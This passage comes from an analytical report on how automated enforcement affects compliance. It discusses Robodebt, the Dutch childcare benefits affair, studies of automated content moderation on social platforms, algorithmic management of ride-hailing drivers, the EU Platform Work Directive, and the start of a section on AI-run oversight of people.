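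Low numbers of disputes also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. When the share of debts that were reduced fell from 16% to 8%, Manthorpe treated this as an improvement and noted that the new rate was close to that of the department's other debt programmes. But the department usually discovered a false debt only if the person contested it. If one in five people with a false debt gets it corrected, the recorded error rate is a fifth of the real one. An authority can therefore appear to make fewer mistakes by making appeals harder.

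### The court challenge and the settlements

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Once the scheme was running, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal. It corrected those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them.

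Two recipients then went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration that averaging alone could not establish the debt. Litigation therefore ended Robodebt, whereas Ontario's government ended its speed camera program after drivers complained.

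The government later refunded A$746 million and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action, and in 2021 the court approved about A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which gave recipients grounds to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In September 2025 the two sides signed a new settlement for up to A$475 million in further compensation, and the court approved it in June 2026.

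People who registered in time and from whom the government had recovered too much can either take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss or apply for an individual assessment. Beach notes that many deaths connected to the debts have been documented, and the settlement allows some bereaved relatives to claim for psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments are expected to begin in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system's full launch.

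The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support, a clear route to review automated decisions, and a general rule against collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. That rule would do the most to relieve the pressure on people to pay debts they doubt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to cover part of the cost. From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to decide which applications to check. The model scored each application based on patterns in earlier ones, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores, usually without knowing why the model had selected them. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful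 and discriminatory.

Unlike Robodebt's software, the model did not calculate debts. Officials decided whether to stop an allowance and demand repayment, and they sometimes chose their targets without a model. In one investigation, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it. The wrongful accusations date back to 2005, eight years before the model came into use, so the model cannot have caused them all.

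Under harsh Dutch law, small errors led to very large debts. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €10,000 a year, of which the allowance covered €9,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €800 of their €1,000 share, a proportionate rule might reclaim a few hundred euros, or at most €1,800 if it reduced the allowance by a fifth. The tax authority would reclaim the whole €9,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so for years appeals to an independent human judge gave these parents little protection. Parents whom officials labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders also could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

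As in Australia, an internal warning had little effect. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. She later became the junior minister responsible for redress. A parliamentary inquiry blamed officials, legislators and the courts in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party nevertheless won the most seats in the election that March.

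### Later trust, benefit claims and compliance

Many people affected by Robodebt have said they lost trust in the government. One recipient, whose evidence to the Senate appears in *Robodebt* (2022), asked, "How do you trust a system that treats you like that?" The Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice*, concluded that the scheme had made people less willing to engage with government services. Neither source measured how many people changed their behaviour. *Distress amplification* (2023), by the Australian think tank Per Capita, noted a "dearth of empirical research" on the scheme's impact.

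Braithwaite predicts that people whom the government has harmed will keep their distance from it, and that some will move into undeclared work. Self-interest could also lead people to undeclared work, because Robodebt started from wages that employers had reported and had no record to average for someone paid in cash. Honest declarations gave people with irregular work little protection. This incentive is plausible, but it isn't evidence that people responded to it, and those who need a benefit to pay the rent may keep claiming it even if they don't trust the agency.

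Dutch election results and national surveys of trust cannot show whether the automated debts changed people's compliance. Voters had many other concerns in March 2021, and riots over a pandemic curfew had broken out eight days after the government resigned. A better study would follow individuals. Robodebt's letters went out over several years, so researchers could compare people who received one early with similar people who had not yet received one, and see whether the first group became less likely to claim benefits or file tax returns.

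### Separating the causes

Both scandals combined unlawful or excessively harsh rules, false or inflated debts, and procedures that made mistakes hard to correct. Any of these could have caused the anger that followed. A polite official who demanded A$6,435 from someone who owed nothing would still have done serious harm, so the cases do not show that bad procedure alone caused the damage.

The two cases also don't show how people would respond to a more capable AI system. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the Dutch model produced a risk score. People decided to use averaging, to leave out the phone number and to reclaim whole allowances. A far more sophisticated program that applied the same rules would have produced many of the same debts, although one that could evaluate its instructions might have detected that the calculations made no sense.

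Australian records allow a few comparisons. Some people turned out to owe at least as much as the government had recovered from them and others owed nothing, but both groups went through much the same procedure. If the people who owed nothing later became much less willing to deal with the government than those who did owe money, that would suggest that wrong outcomes mattered most. If both groups reacted alike, the procedure would be a more likely cause.

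Robodebt's procedure also improved while the unlawful rule stayed in place. After early 2017 the department put a helpline number on its letters, hired more staff and began telephoning people before raising debts. Complaints to the Ombudsman about data matching fell from 459 in January 2017 to 80 in December 2018. Better treatment may have reduced discontent, but media attention had also faded. Complaints rose for a time when the department began pursuing people who had not replied. In April 2019 Manthorpe said the process was fairer and more transparent, and seven months later the government abandoned debts based solely on averaging.

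## Social media users whose posts are removed by software

Nobody seems to have tracked whether people billed by Robodebt obeyed fewer rules afterwards. Social media companies can track this among their own users because they log every post and penalty. The results may not apply to a benefits office, because a deleted comment matters far less than a false debt and users who resent a platform's rules can leave. But the records cover millions of people and show what users did as well as what they thought.

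### From a score to a suspension

Facebook's system for comments that threaten or incite violence followed the usual sequence in 2022. A classifier, a program trained to recognise a particular kind of content, scored each new comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment without telling the author, and other users saw it only if they changed a setting to show all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook immediately deleted the comment and warned the author. Authors who had recently broken a rule also could not post for 24 hours. Platforms can escalate to longer suspensions and permanent bans, and many let users appeal.

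Social media platforms remove so many posts that they can give few users an individual hearing. On Reddit, removal notices replaced over 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, according to Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*.

### Comments on either side of a threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compares Facebook users whose comments scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with users whose comments scored just below it. If the threshold were 0.90, for example, Facebook would delete a comment that scored 0.901 but not one that scored 0.899, although the two hardly differ. If the people who wrote them behave differently afterwards, the deletion is the likely cause. This method avoids comparing people whose comments are deleted with everyone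 else, which would be misleading because the first group is probably more aggressive to begin with. It also avoids a randomised trial, which would mean deliberately leaving some violent threats online.

In practice the threshold was not strict. User reports could lead Facebook to delete a comment below it, and other systems spared some comments above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

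effect of deletion = change in later violations / change in the chance of deletion.

For example, if the chance of deletion jumps by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, deletion prevents 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 violations per person.

The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults between June and August 2022. A later violation meant a comment that Facebook went on to hide or delete. These are the estimated effects on people who had not broken a rule recently and so received only a warning:

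| Days after the comment | Change in violations per person | Change in comments per person |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.117 | −4.6 |
| 14 | −0.144 | −5.7 |
| 21 | −0.196 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.192 | −2.0 (not significant) |

People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week. Deletion cut violations by about half that week and comments by about a third. The violation rate was about 1.8 per 100 comments below the threshold (0.23/13), and the estimates imply about 1.3 per 100 after a deletion (0.113/8.4). This drop of roughly a quarter suggests that people became more careful, but much of the fall in violations came from their commenting less.

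Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while the effect on commenting wore off. The evidence for a lasting effect on rule-breaking is weaker than this suggests, because each period in the table includes the earlier ones. Of the 0.192 violations prevented over 28 days, 0.117 were prevented in the first week, which leaves about 0.025 a week for the other three. This comparison is rough because the samples for the longer periods were smaller, but it suggests that most of the benefit came early. Commenting may have recovered, although the margin of error at 28 days also allows for a loss of ten comments per person.

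Repeat offenders, who also got the 24-hour suspension, had 0.277 fewer violations over 28 days, not counting the suspension itself. The reduction looks larger than for first offenders, but the margins of error overlap and the two groups had different histories, so the comparison does not show that adding a suspension to a warning reduces violations further.

Deleting a comment also reduced violations by other people in shorter threads. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion prevented about 0.95 later violations, while threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5. Excluding the original author, the reduction was 0.88. Longer threads showed no clear effect. Other users probably had one less insult to answer, or one less bad example to copy, which had also mattered in the traffic-light experiment. They cannot have been reacting to the punishment, because Facebook gave them no sign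 that it had deleted anything.

These results show that automated enforcement can change behaviour, at least for borderline comments, but not why. Each deletion came with a warning that told authors about the rule and reminded them that Facebook could punish them. Learning the rule and fearing punishment would both reduce violations, whether or not anyone thought the procedure fair.

### When the platform hides a post silently

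Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author's later violations, possibly because authors did not know their comments had been hidden. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) favour this explanation in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, which reports their two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who use their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which cut users' views of such comments by 12%. In the second, a classifier scored posts as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial changed how many offensive posts or comments people wrote.

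Deletion may well be effective because users are notified of it, but the Nextdoor trials did not test that. They randomly varied whose feed the platform filtered, not whose posts it hid, so an offensive post disappeared from some neighbours' feeds whichever group its author was in. The trials therefore show the effects of seeing less offensive content, but not of having one's own content hidden from others.

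The Nextdoor result seems to conflict with the effect on other users in Facebook's short threads. However, before the second trial, only about one in 1,700 of the posts that Nextdoor users viewed was offensive, so there were few bad examples to remove. Users also very rarely wrote anything offensive themselves. The researchers estimated that the trial could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is about half of the average number written, so it could have missed a smaller reduction.

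There is better evidence that it helps to send users a message about their posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a large randomised trial on Twitter that prompted people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. People who saw the prompt sent fewer offensive replies at the time and wrote fewer offensive tweets later. The prompt carried no penalty, so fear of punishment is a less plausible explanation for its effect than for that of Facebook's warnings.

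### Users who felt fairly treated

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, linked users' opinions of their treatment to their later violations. They sent a survey invitation to users who had broken a rule on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm in the previous 30 days. Twitter had made these users acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet themselves before they could use the site again. Of the 186,405 accounts that saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it.

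In the 90 days after the survey, 22% broke a rule again. Those who thought the process had been fair were slightly less likely to do so, after adjusting for earlier violations. The standardised coefficient is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram, so a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a fall of two or three percentage points in reoffending. Perceived fairness and past violations together explained 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

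The survey also asked about separate elements of fair treatment:

| Statement | Correlation with overall fairness | Correlation with reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| Twitter treats everyone the same | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Twitter clearly explained why my tweet wasn't allowed | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Twitter gave me an opportunity to provide my point of view | 0.42 | −0.03 |

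Voice had the weakest links and respect the strongest, even though these users had no direct contact with anyone at Twitter. They may have judged respect by the wording of the notice or by their general opinion of Twitter.

Katsaros and colleagues also argue that fair procedure matters more for reoffending than whether users agreed with the decision. In their model, both affect reoffending only through overall fairness. Multiplying the coefficients along each path, as in Walters and Bolger's analysis, gives −0.036 for procedure (0.52 × −0.07) and −0.025 for agreement (0.35 × −0.07). The difference is about half a percentage point of reoffending, which is too small to guide a platform's choice between better notices and better decisions.

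These findings are correlational. Users who respect Twitter's rules may both rate the process favourably and behave better afterwards. The survey also suggests that some people reoffend because they don't know the rules. About a third of respondents said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, while fewer than 2% said they wanted to harm someone. One in ten thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour, even after it had just enforced one against them.

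A similar survey at Facebook also found that users who felt fairly treated broke fewer rules later. The survey appears in *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School. The initiative's director, Matthew Katsaros, previously worked at Facebook and Twitter. The Facebook researchers then ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause. In the week after a removal, a randomly chosen group of users received extra material about the platform's rules. They later broke slightly fewer rules than the comparison group and submitted fewer appeals. As with Queensland's letter to speeding drivers, the effect could come from feeling better treated or simply from what they learned.

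### Explanations on Reddit

Having a post removed surprises many Reddit users. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after they lost a post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Respondents who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again.

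Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. According to SMGI, the researchers estimated that explaining every removal could make further removals 20% less likely, and full comments seemed to work better than short tags. In a newer analysis of about 10,000 users, described by Alsup, Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that people broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines.

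Neither Reddit study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain removals to users who seem well-meaning, and those users would probably have improved anyway. The 20% estimate is therefore better read as a rough upper limit. Together with Facebook's experiment, the studies suggest that explanations modestly reduce repeat violations.

An explanation does not seem to need a human author. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found no significant advantage for explanations from human moderators over those from bots. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, went further, using 11.8 million removal messages posted between 2021 and 2025. They gave each user one score for withdrawal (w), meaning an unusually steep fall in posting, and another for continued rule-breaking (v). Their compliance score was

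(1 − w) × (1 − v),

so a person who stopped posting did not count as complying. On this scale from 0 to 1, users whom a bot had moderated scored 0.045 higher than those moderated from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than those who heard from a shared team account. They were also less likely to withdraw.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the human-AI fairness gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users see a bot's message as a rule being applied impersonally, but feel judged when the message comes from a person. This difference may also explain how workers reacted to bad news from AI managers.

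But bots and people handled different cases. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new or had too few approval points from other users, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. This difference could explain some of the bots' advantage, since having a new account is not shameful and the problem goes away with time. It cannot explain all of it, because the advantage persisted within each type of violation and was larger for harmful content. Even within a type, though, bots may handle the clearest cases and leave the more disputable ones to people. Since many of these bots checked simple conditions, the result may not apply to a language model that interprets what a post means.

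In the same data, longer messages were associated with more continued rule-breaking, particularly after harmful or illegal posts, which complicates the advice to explain more. But moderators may write longer messages to difficult users, which would produce this pattern even if the length did no harm.

In a review of research on procedural justice and moderation, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler conclude that algorithms and fair treatment do not necessarily conflict, because designers can build explanation, respect and voice into an automated process. The Reddit evidence supports their conclusion about explanation but has much less bearing on voice, because receiving a removal message does not in itself give users a say.

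### What appeals can show

Appeals are the main form of voice that platforms offer. SMGI argues that a button marked "appeal" is not a real appeal, because users cannot say anything by pressing it, and recommends a text box or a set of questions. That advice follows from the relational account of fair treatment. None of the studies above randomly assigned which users could appeal, so they cannot show whether appeals reduce repeat violations. The link between voice and reoffending at Twitter was weak, so it gives no reason to expect a large effect.

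Appeals help correct mistakes in any case, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when they remove or demote a post. Without that notice, few authors would know there was anything to contest. As with Robodebt, however, appeal figures leave out the mistakes that nobody contests. They can also exaggerate the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. One in ten authors whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, and so does one in fifty of the others. The platform receives 24,000 appeals and, if it judges them all correctly, restores 5,000 posts. It could report that it reversed 21% of the decisions people appealed, or 0.5% of all its removals, while the true error rate is 5%.

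A fall in appeals is just as ambiguous. Facebook users may have appealed less after learning about the rules because they now agreed with the removal, or because they thought an appeal would fail.

### People who stop posting

Someone who gives up on a platform commits no further violations there, so a simple count of repeat offences cannot distinguish leaving from reform and probably makes deletion look more effective than it is. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also counted comments and found that people posted less in the first two weeks, but they did not separately analyse those who quit. Anyone who moved to another site and kept making threats there would appear to have stopped. So would anyone who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed, because the same system that deleted the first comment also counted later violations.

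In the Twitter survey, users leaving the site could have the opposite effect and hide some of the benefit of fair treatment. Imagine 100 users who felt unfairly treated and 100 who felt fairly treated. In the first group, 20 leave and a quarter of the remaining 80 reoffend. In the second, five leave and a fifth of the remaining 95 reoffend. The records would show 20 reoffenders in the first group and 19 in the second, almost no difference, even though the rates among those who stayed were 25% and 20%. The survey also never reached about a fifth of eligible accounts, in some cases because the owner had already left or Twitter had removed the account.

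Zhou and colleagues deal with the problem best by scoring withdrawal separately, and their results suggest that withdrawal is large enough to matter. The average withdrawal score was 0.145 after harmful or illegal posts and 0.081 after formatting mistakes. A platform may be content to lose people who post the worst material, and some of its success comes from such departures. A tax office or a court cannot count on the people it penalises going elsewhere.

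## Drivers and other workers managed by software

People who drive or deliver for an app can leave it, as social media users can, but they lose income when they do. While they work for it, software supervises almost everything they do. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the OECD defines algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. Unlike a speed camera, which checks drivers at one spot on the road, a ride-hailing app tracks them through every trip. It also determines which passengers they get, what they earn and whether they can work tomorrow.

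### From the trip offer to the suspension

*Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) describes how Uber managed its drivers in New York in 2016. The app offered a driver a nearby passenger but hid the destination until the pick-up. Uber could warn drivers who cancelled often, or block them temporarily or permanently. During the trip, the passenger could follow the route on a map. Uber then calculated the fare from the distance and time, multiplied it if demand was high (surge pricing), and usually kept 20–30%.

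Passengers rated 73.5% of trips. The average driver had 4.74 stars out of 5, and Uber considered deactivating anyone below 4.5. A driver who received only five-star and one-star ratings would fall below 4.5 if more than one in eight were one-star. About 3% of drivers faced deactivation.

Fear of a low rating can make drivers who don't accept the system do things that no rule requires. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

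In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that Uber's systems could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. The suspected fraud included unnecessary detours to inflate fares, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had dropped the policies years ago and would appeal.

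Software that manages workers can make many mistakes. Nearly a third of the platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them.

### Detours by taxi and Uber drivers

Detours are a useful measure of compliance because the driver gains at the passenger's expense, and a visitor to the city may never notice. Liu and colleagues paired taxi and Uber trips that started within 15 minutes of each other, on the same street and in the same direction, and ended equally close together. Both drivers in a pair therefore faced the same traffic and had the same best route. The main sample contained 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016.

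| Type of trip | Taxi fare | Extra distance driven by taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips within Manhattan | Metered | Baseline |
| Between Manhattan and JFK airport | Flat $52 | 0.9% |
| Other airport trips, mostly LaGuardia | Metered | 8.0% |

Taxi drivers took longer routes when a detour earned them more money. On metered airport trips, their routes were about 8% longer, which adds roughly 0.8 miles to a trip of about ten miles, or $2 at the taxi rate of $2.50 a mile. The gap was 7.0% for local passengers and 8.9% for visitors. It almost disappeared on JFK trips, where a detour earned the driver nothing.

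This pattern counts against the explanation that Uber drivers simply had better navigation, which should have helped them at least as much on the longer trips to JFK. Between LaGuardia and Midtown, taxi drivers who took the longest of three routes needed 5% more time than those who took the middle one, which counts against the explanation that they chose longer routes because they were faster. But they arrived sooner than those who took the shortest route, so not every long route cheated the passenger.

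Another possibility is that more honest drivers choose Uber. To check, Liu and colleagues looked at 1,999 people who had moved from taxis to Uber between 2013 and 2016. These people had taken long routes as taxi drivers, but by 2016 the remaining taxi drivers were driving 5.4% further on metered airport trips than those who had switched. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the working conditions, though the smaller gap means that differences between the people may explain some of it.

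The study cannot separate the effects of different working conditions. Uber passengers could watch the route, give a low rating and complain easily. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while one taxi trip in 6,356 led to a complaint. Uber drivers also kept slightly less of the money from an extra mile than taxi drivers did. Passengers did much of the supervising, and the software made it easy for them to report what they saw. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the researchers.

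Surge pricing tests whether these penalties are large enough. Let g be the extra fare from a detour at normal prices, s the surge multiplier, and w the earnings a driver loses by spending longer on the trip. With p × f as the expected penalty, as before, a driver who cares only about money takes the direct route when

p × f + w > s × g.

If a detour adds $2 to the fare but costs the driver $1 in lost earnings and $1.50 in expected penalties, the direct route pays better at normal prices. At a surge multiplier of 1.5, the detour adds $3 and pays better than the direct route. In the published version of the paper, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021) report that Uber drivers did take longer routes on airport trips during surge pricing. The effect was small in the 2019 estimates, at 1.6 percentage points on metered airport trips, and it could partly reflect taxi drivers detouring less when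 passengers were plentiful.

Protte and Djawadi, whose card-game experiment found that people told bigger lies to a machine with secret rules, cite this study as showing that Uber drivers took more detours than taxi drivers during surge pricing. The 2019 estimates imply the opposite, since taxi routes were still about 7% longer than Uber routes at those times.

### Tighter control and worse behaviour

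By contrast, a survey of Chinese drivers linked tighter algorithmic control to misconduct towards passengers. *Does algorithmic control facilitate platform workers’ deviant behavior toward customers?* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2024) surveyed 377 ride-hailing drivers online in three phases. Drivers who reported tighter control were more likely to feel that their self-control was exhausted, and exhausted drivers reported more misconduct. The link between control and exhaustion was weaker among drivers who found the algorithm transparent, and the link between exhaustion and misconduct was weaker among those who depended more on the income.

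The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which could be very small. In a sample of 377, a correlation of just over 0.1 is statistically significant but accounts for only about 1% of the variation in behaviour.

The survey also cannot establish cause and effect. Drivers who treat passengers badly get more complaints and warnings, which could make the control feel tighter. Long hours in heavy traffic could make drivers both resent the app and lose their temper. Spacing the questions over three phases only slightly reduces these problems. The proposed mechanism, which psychologists call ego depletion, is also in doubt because large laboratory replications have found little or no effect. *Gig worker’s perceived algorithmic management, stress appraisal, and destructive deviant behavior* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes misconduct to stress instead,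 but it also relies on a survey.

The New York and Chinese results can both be true. Close supervision could reduce misconduct that leaves evidence while making drivers less considerate in other ways. A detour leaves a record that a passenger can use to get a refund, but a rude remark may leave no record. The results may also differ because the New York study compared Uber with taxis, while every driver in the Chinese survey worked under an algorithm.

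### Being watched by software or by a person

Experiments can vary the supervisor while keeping the work the same. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person. In the next two, students on a video call came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to monitor them. The feed was an ordinary account that the researchers controlled. Partway through, all groups got a message saying they were not producing enough ideas. In the fourth, people imagined working in a call centre that analysed their calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development.

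| Participants and measure | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 107 adults: wish to resist (1–7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 157 students: criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 157 students: ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 117 students: criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 117 students: ideas produced alone | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| 422 adults, evaluation: intention to quit (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
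| 392 adults, development: intention to quit (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.55 |

In the first student experiment, the research assistant delivered the message in person, while the AI sent it in writing. In the second experiment, both sent it in writing, and the differences were smaller but remained.

Schlund and Zitek count both the criticism and the smaller number of ideas as resistance, which they attribute to a loss of autonomy. People worry that software will misread what they are doing, so they feel they have to behave in a narrower way. In the second student experiment, lower autonomy predicted criticism but not the number of ideas. Students may have had fewer ideas because the AI distracted them or made them nervous, which would not be resistance. Some may also have held back criticism of the research assistant out of politeness.

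Workers may find feedback easier to accept when it is meant to help them develop, because they can interpret it themselves. Someone whose smartwatch misses a bike ride can ignore the mistake, unless an insurer uses the same figure to set their premium. In the call-centre experiment, the algorithm's disadvantage relative to a human supervisor disappeared when the purpose was development. The purpose mattered more than the type of supervisor. Under the algorithm, the intention to quit was 0.86 points lower when the purpose was development rather than evaluation. The gap between algorithm and human under evaluation was only 0.28 points and not quite significant. A ride-hailing company is unlikely to get the same benefit by calling its ratings "feedback" if it still uses them to suspend drivers.

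Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argue that people may accept tracking more readily when they believe no human is watching. This fits the idea that people dislike being judged, but Schlund and Zitek think it applies mainly where the results have no outside consequences.

### Bonuses with a threshold fixed in advance

*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports an online experiment from Hamburg in which performance was lower under automation, but ratings of fairness were not. Some participants acted as workers and chose how well to perform, while others acted as managers. In the ordinary process, the manager saw the worker's performance and then decided whether to grant a bonus. In the automated process, the manager set a threshold for the bonus before knowing the worker's performance, and an algorithm applied it. The experimenter paid the bonus, so managers had no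 financial reason to refuse it.

Workers chose notably lower performance when the process was automated, whether the manager had chosen automation or it had been assigned at random. Their ratings of fairness and trust did not differ significantly between the two processes, but their expectations of the threshold did. Strobel therefore links the lower performance to these expectations. Workers facing a fixed threshold have no reason to exceed it, whereas extra effort might sway a manager who has yet to decide. This explanation is tentative because the experiment did not assign expectations at random.

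People set the threshold in both processes, so the result is about committing to a rule in advance, not about artificial intelligence. A language model that judged finished work with some discretion might resemble the human manager more than the algorithm. The experiment also measured effort rather than obedience, since aiming low broke no rule.

### Complaint, minimal compliance, collective action and leaving

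Workers who dislike an app's supervision may disobey it, but they can also complain and still comply. The Dutch investigation of Uber began after complaints from 171 French drivers, who could have followed every instruction while they pursued their case.

Minimal compliance means doing what the app requires and no more. *Making out While Driving* (2016), a four-year study of ride-hailing, describes some drivers who offered passengers gifts and extra services to win high ratings, and others who cut out anything extra to earn more for their time. A count of broken rules would not distinguish the two groups. Other drivers refuse some of the work. *‘Don't take a poo!'* reports that drivers in a large Canadian city mocked Uber's shared rides, which they considered risky, and avoided them despite the threat of penalties.

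Workers who take collective action, such as a strike, openly stop complying in order to change the rules. Software can penalise them for it even if nobody intended that. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

When workers quit a platform, those who remain can look more obedient as a group, as also happens when users leave social media. A platform's records also miss people who never join. Xing's *Why do some taxi drivers in China turn down e-hailing* studies drivers in Xi'an who kept driving taxis even though app drivers earned about 20–30% more in 2018. Xing argues that they valued their community with other taxi drivers, which was harder to maintain under an app's control.

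### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Directive presumes they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor and make decisions about them, and may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

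Workers can ask for an explanation of significant automated decisions, have a human review them and contest the result. A platform that suspends an account must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. This requirement protects workers more than an appeal does, because an appeal corrects a mistake only after the worker has lost income. It also resembles the preference of job applicants in the hiring experiment, who valued human involvement more than an appeal or an explanation.

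All but four EU states missed the deadline to implement the Directive, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had applied parts of the Directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had no draft law in late September, when its upper house asked the government for one, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

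No study seems to have measured whether these rights make workers more compliant. The closest evidence is the finding about transparency among Chinese drivers, which is only a correlation. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) links trust, privacy concerns and fairness to whether online workers comply with surveillance or resist it, but it also relies on a survey.

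In theory, human review could either strengthen or weaken deterrence. The earlier condition with errors multiplies the expected penalty by (1 − a − c), where a is the chance of clearing a guilty person and c is the chance of penalising an innocent one. Suppose review cuts c from 20% to 5% but raises a from 5% to 10%, because some reviewers believe false excuses. The multiplier rises from 0.75 to 0.85, so misconduct becomes less attractive. If reviewers instead cleared 30% of guilty drivers, the multiplier would be 0.65, lower than without review.

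Researchers could compare cancellations, detours and passenger complaints in the four countries that adopted the Directive on time with those in countries that adopt it later. But the Directive also changes workers' employment status, and possibly their pay, so a platform could test the effect of human review more cleanly by introducing it in randomly chosen cities.

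## Oversight run by AI systems: what would make it stable

The EU's Platform Work Directive lets software monitor workers but leaves the decision to suspend them to a human. A government or company could instead let AI systems monitor people, decide cases and impose penalties with little human involvement. Such a regime would be stable if people kept complying when detection weakened, serious errors came to light, or opponents organised against it. High compliance under ordinary conditions would not be enough to show this.

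No country appears to have AI-run oversight in full operation. Albania has attracted the most attention, by appointing an AI system to its cabinet.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute. Procurement is how a government chooses the companies it buys from, and corrupt officials can steer contracts to friends or to firms that pay bribes. If software awarded the contracts, companies would depend on an AI authority for much of their income.

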